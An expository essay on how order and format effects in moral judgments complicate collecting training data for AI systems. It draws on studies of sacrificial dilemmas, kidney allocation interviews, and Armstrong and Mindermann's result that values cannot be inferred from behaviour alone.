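Even careful annotators can rank two acts differently depending on how they are asked. *Moral preference reversals*, which covers six studies with 719 participants in all, reports such a reversal between separate and side-by-side ratings. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, an earlier presentation of the research by Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023), describes one study in which 305 people judged versions of six dilemmas. Each dilemma had a direct version, in which someone violently kills a person to save 100 others, and an indirect version, in which someone causes a death through an intervening mechanism to save five.

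People who saw only one version of each dilemma gave indirect killing an average rightness rating of 1.32 and direct killing 0.13. People who saw both versions on the same page gave them 0.50 and 0.59, respectively. The change between the two formats was statistically significant, and seeing the acts together clearly removed the preference for indirect killing. It created hardly any preference for direct killing, since the new gap of 0.09 is tiny compared with a standard deviation of nearly 3.

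Other studies compared choosing and rating with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two acts equally right. If someone answers that killing directly to save 20 people is as right as killing indirectly to save five, they imply that killing directly to save 100 is better than the indirect killing. The table shows how often, on average, people favoured killing directly to save 100 over killing indirectly to save five.

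| How people answered | Favoured direct killing to save 100 |
|---|---|
| Chose the more right act | 60% |
| Rated both acts | 53% |
| Filled in the missing number | 92–93% |

These figures come from different groups, but 134 students who did both kinds of task about two weeks apart gave similar results, with 53% for choosing and rating and 86% for matching. Filling in a number probably makes people concentrate on the number of lives. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found the same pattern in more ordinary cases, where one treatment was more effective and the other gave patients a better quality of life. Across three studies, 500 participants gave effectiveness more priority when matching than when choosing or rating. They also gave it more priority when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one after the other.

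Developers usually collect pairwise comparisons, which are one of several possible formats. Delphi learned mainly from judgments of single situations, while most reward models learn from comparisons. Because of this difference, two systems could rank the same acts differently even if the same people supplied the data.

One sensible policy is to match the format of the judgments to the system's task. A system that helps to allocate kidneys has to compare patients, so its developers should collect comparisons. A system that tells users whether something they did was wrong will usually judge one act at a time. Matching the format makes the training data relevant to the task, but doesn't make the judgments correct. For instance, *If you're going to do wrong, at least do it right* (2018) raises the possibility that judging two dilemmas together polarises people's moral judgments.

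### Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Even a more powerful system could not learn both what people value and where they go wrong from behaviour alone, however much it observed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person's values by a reward function R, and everything that turns those values into actions, including biases and mistakes, by a planner p. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any proposed R, some p produces exactly that behaviour.

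For example, three absurd explanations fit any behaviour at all:

- The person values nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- The person values the opposite, and gets it wrong every time.

More data cannot exclude these explanations, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The absurd explanations are among the simplest because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of somebody's values and biases probably needs a longer program, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Reversing both the values and the planner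 in an explanation also produces another that is about as simple.

They illustrate the difficulty with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She stays in. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe from his betting that his hand is stronger. These opposite aims lead to the same move. We could learn more by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she would then act on what she wants.

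The order effect on Switch has the same structure. Suppose a group of people approve of turning the trolley when they read Switch first and disapprove when they read it after Footbridge. They may value saving the greater number, in which case Footbridge distorts their judgment. They may value not killing, in which case they overlook the killing until Footbridge draws attention to it. Or they may think that the right act depends on what one has just read, in which case they have made no mistake. No record of their answers could rule out the third explanation. We reject it because we believe that order has no bearing on right and wrong.

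So a developer who calls order a bias is adding a moral premise to the data. The premise is very good and almost everybody accepts it, but it implies only that the two answers should be the same. To choose between them, the developer needs a second, much more controversial premise, such as that comparing cases helps people notice what matters.

Some influences on moral judgment may not be biases at all. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) studies how decoy options affect ethical choices and discusses how the effect might reflect a reasonable way of deciding for people with limited mental resources. If so, a developer who corrected for the effect would remove part of how people sensibly decide.

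Developers could ask people which of their own answers were mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values also change with the order of the questions. They do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some assumptions about values and mistakes. Developers can build these shared assumptions into a system and let it learn the rest from data. They should state the assumptions openly so that others can object.

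### Which answers a system should learn

The most direct target is what people say now, and some training methods already give recent choices more weight. If someone has changed their mind for a good reason, a system that keeps using their old answer overrules them. But their latest answer may have come at the end of a long session, and current answers include every effect of order and format. This target is most defensible for low-stakes decisions that users can easily correct.

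Keeping only stable answers would filter out many passing influences. It would also fit what people seem to expect of moral judgments, according to *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren, 2022). But it would leave stable prejudices in place and distort the sample. In the kidney retest, people who took more facts about the patients into account were less stable, so discarding unstable answers would give more influence to people who follow simple rules. It would also remove many of the difficult cases on which a system most needs guidance. A developer could instead record the instability, for example by noting that someone chose patient A seven times out of ten, though a system trained on this would still have no information about why the person wavered.

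The answers people give after reflection come closest to the considered judgments that philosophers rely on, and are probably the ones most people would prefer to stand by. But it is hard to decide how much reflection to ask for and under what conditions. If a short pause is not enough, a week of discussion might be, but it would cost far more, and people's conclusions could depend on which arguments they heard first.

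A developer could also collect people's reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney. Most thought that time on the waiting list mattered, but some saw it as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how long a patient had suffered on dialysis, and some as a matter of fairness. These people might agree about one pair of patients and disagree about the next. For example, if a patient has waited a long time but doesn't urgently need a kidney, only those who treat the wait as a sign of need have a reason to ignore it. A developer who collected only choices would discover this difference slowly, if at all.

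In the interviews, half the participants also used thresholds or other non-linear rules, which a simple scoring formula could not capture. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children but did not want to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each child would misrepresent this view, however many choices the developer collected.

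Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but then took them into account as a sign of quality of life. A changed answer is easier to interpret when it comes with a reason. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments. A sample of 20 is too small to show how common any of these patterns is, but it does show that some people think in ways that standard methods cannot represent.

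People can sincerely give reasons that did not cause their moral judgments, like the patient who explained the shovel by mentioning a chicken shed. When asked how they decided, some of the interviewees instead described the policy they would recommend. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, since people who think about their reasons pay more attention to moral rules. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, people who thought about their intuitions instead did not show a similar increase, so extra thought alone does not explain the change. A developer who collects reasons may therefore get more rule-bound judgments than one who doesn't.

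Written principles are the easiest of the targets to criticize, because anyone can read and dispute them before a system applies them to a new case. But people's support for a principle can also depend on irrelevant things. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had academics judge Switch and one other case, then asked whether they endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed it when the other case involved pushing a man by hand, and 50% when it involved dropping him through a trapdoor. The doctrine treats these two acts alike, since both use the man's death as a means. Philosophers' answers differed in the same direction (63% and 57%), but this could be due to chance.

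Principles also do not determine how much weight each should get when they conflict. Most of the people in the kidney interviews liked giving each consideration a weight, but they could not say what the weights should be. "Favour the patient who has waited longest" and "favour the patient with young children" do not determine how many years of waiting should outweigh having young children. Someone has to settle that by judging particular cases, and those judgments depend on order and format like any others.

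Principles and judgments of cases can still correct each other, as they do in reflective equilibrium. A developer could ask about each difficult case in both orders and in more than one format, and limit the extra work by asking for reasons only where the answers differ. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss an issue and try to agree on a policy. Assemblies would also use people's ability to spot inconsistency in others. If an assembly fails to agree, a system trained on its conclusions should report the disagreement and leave the decision to a person. Most of the 20 interviewees wanted similar human involvement in kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, but 17 called for caution and substantial human oversight.
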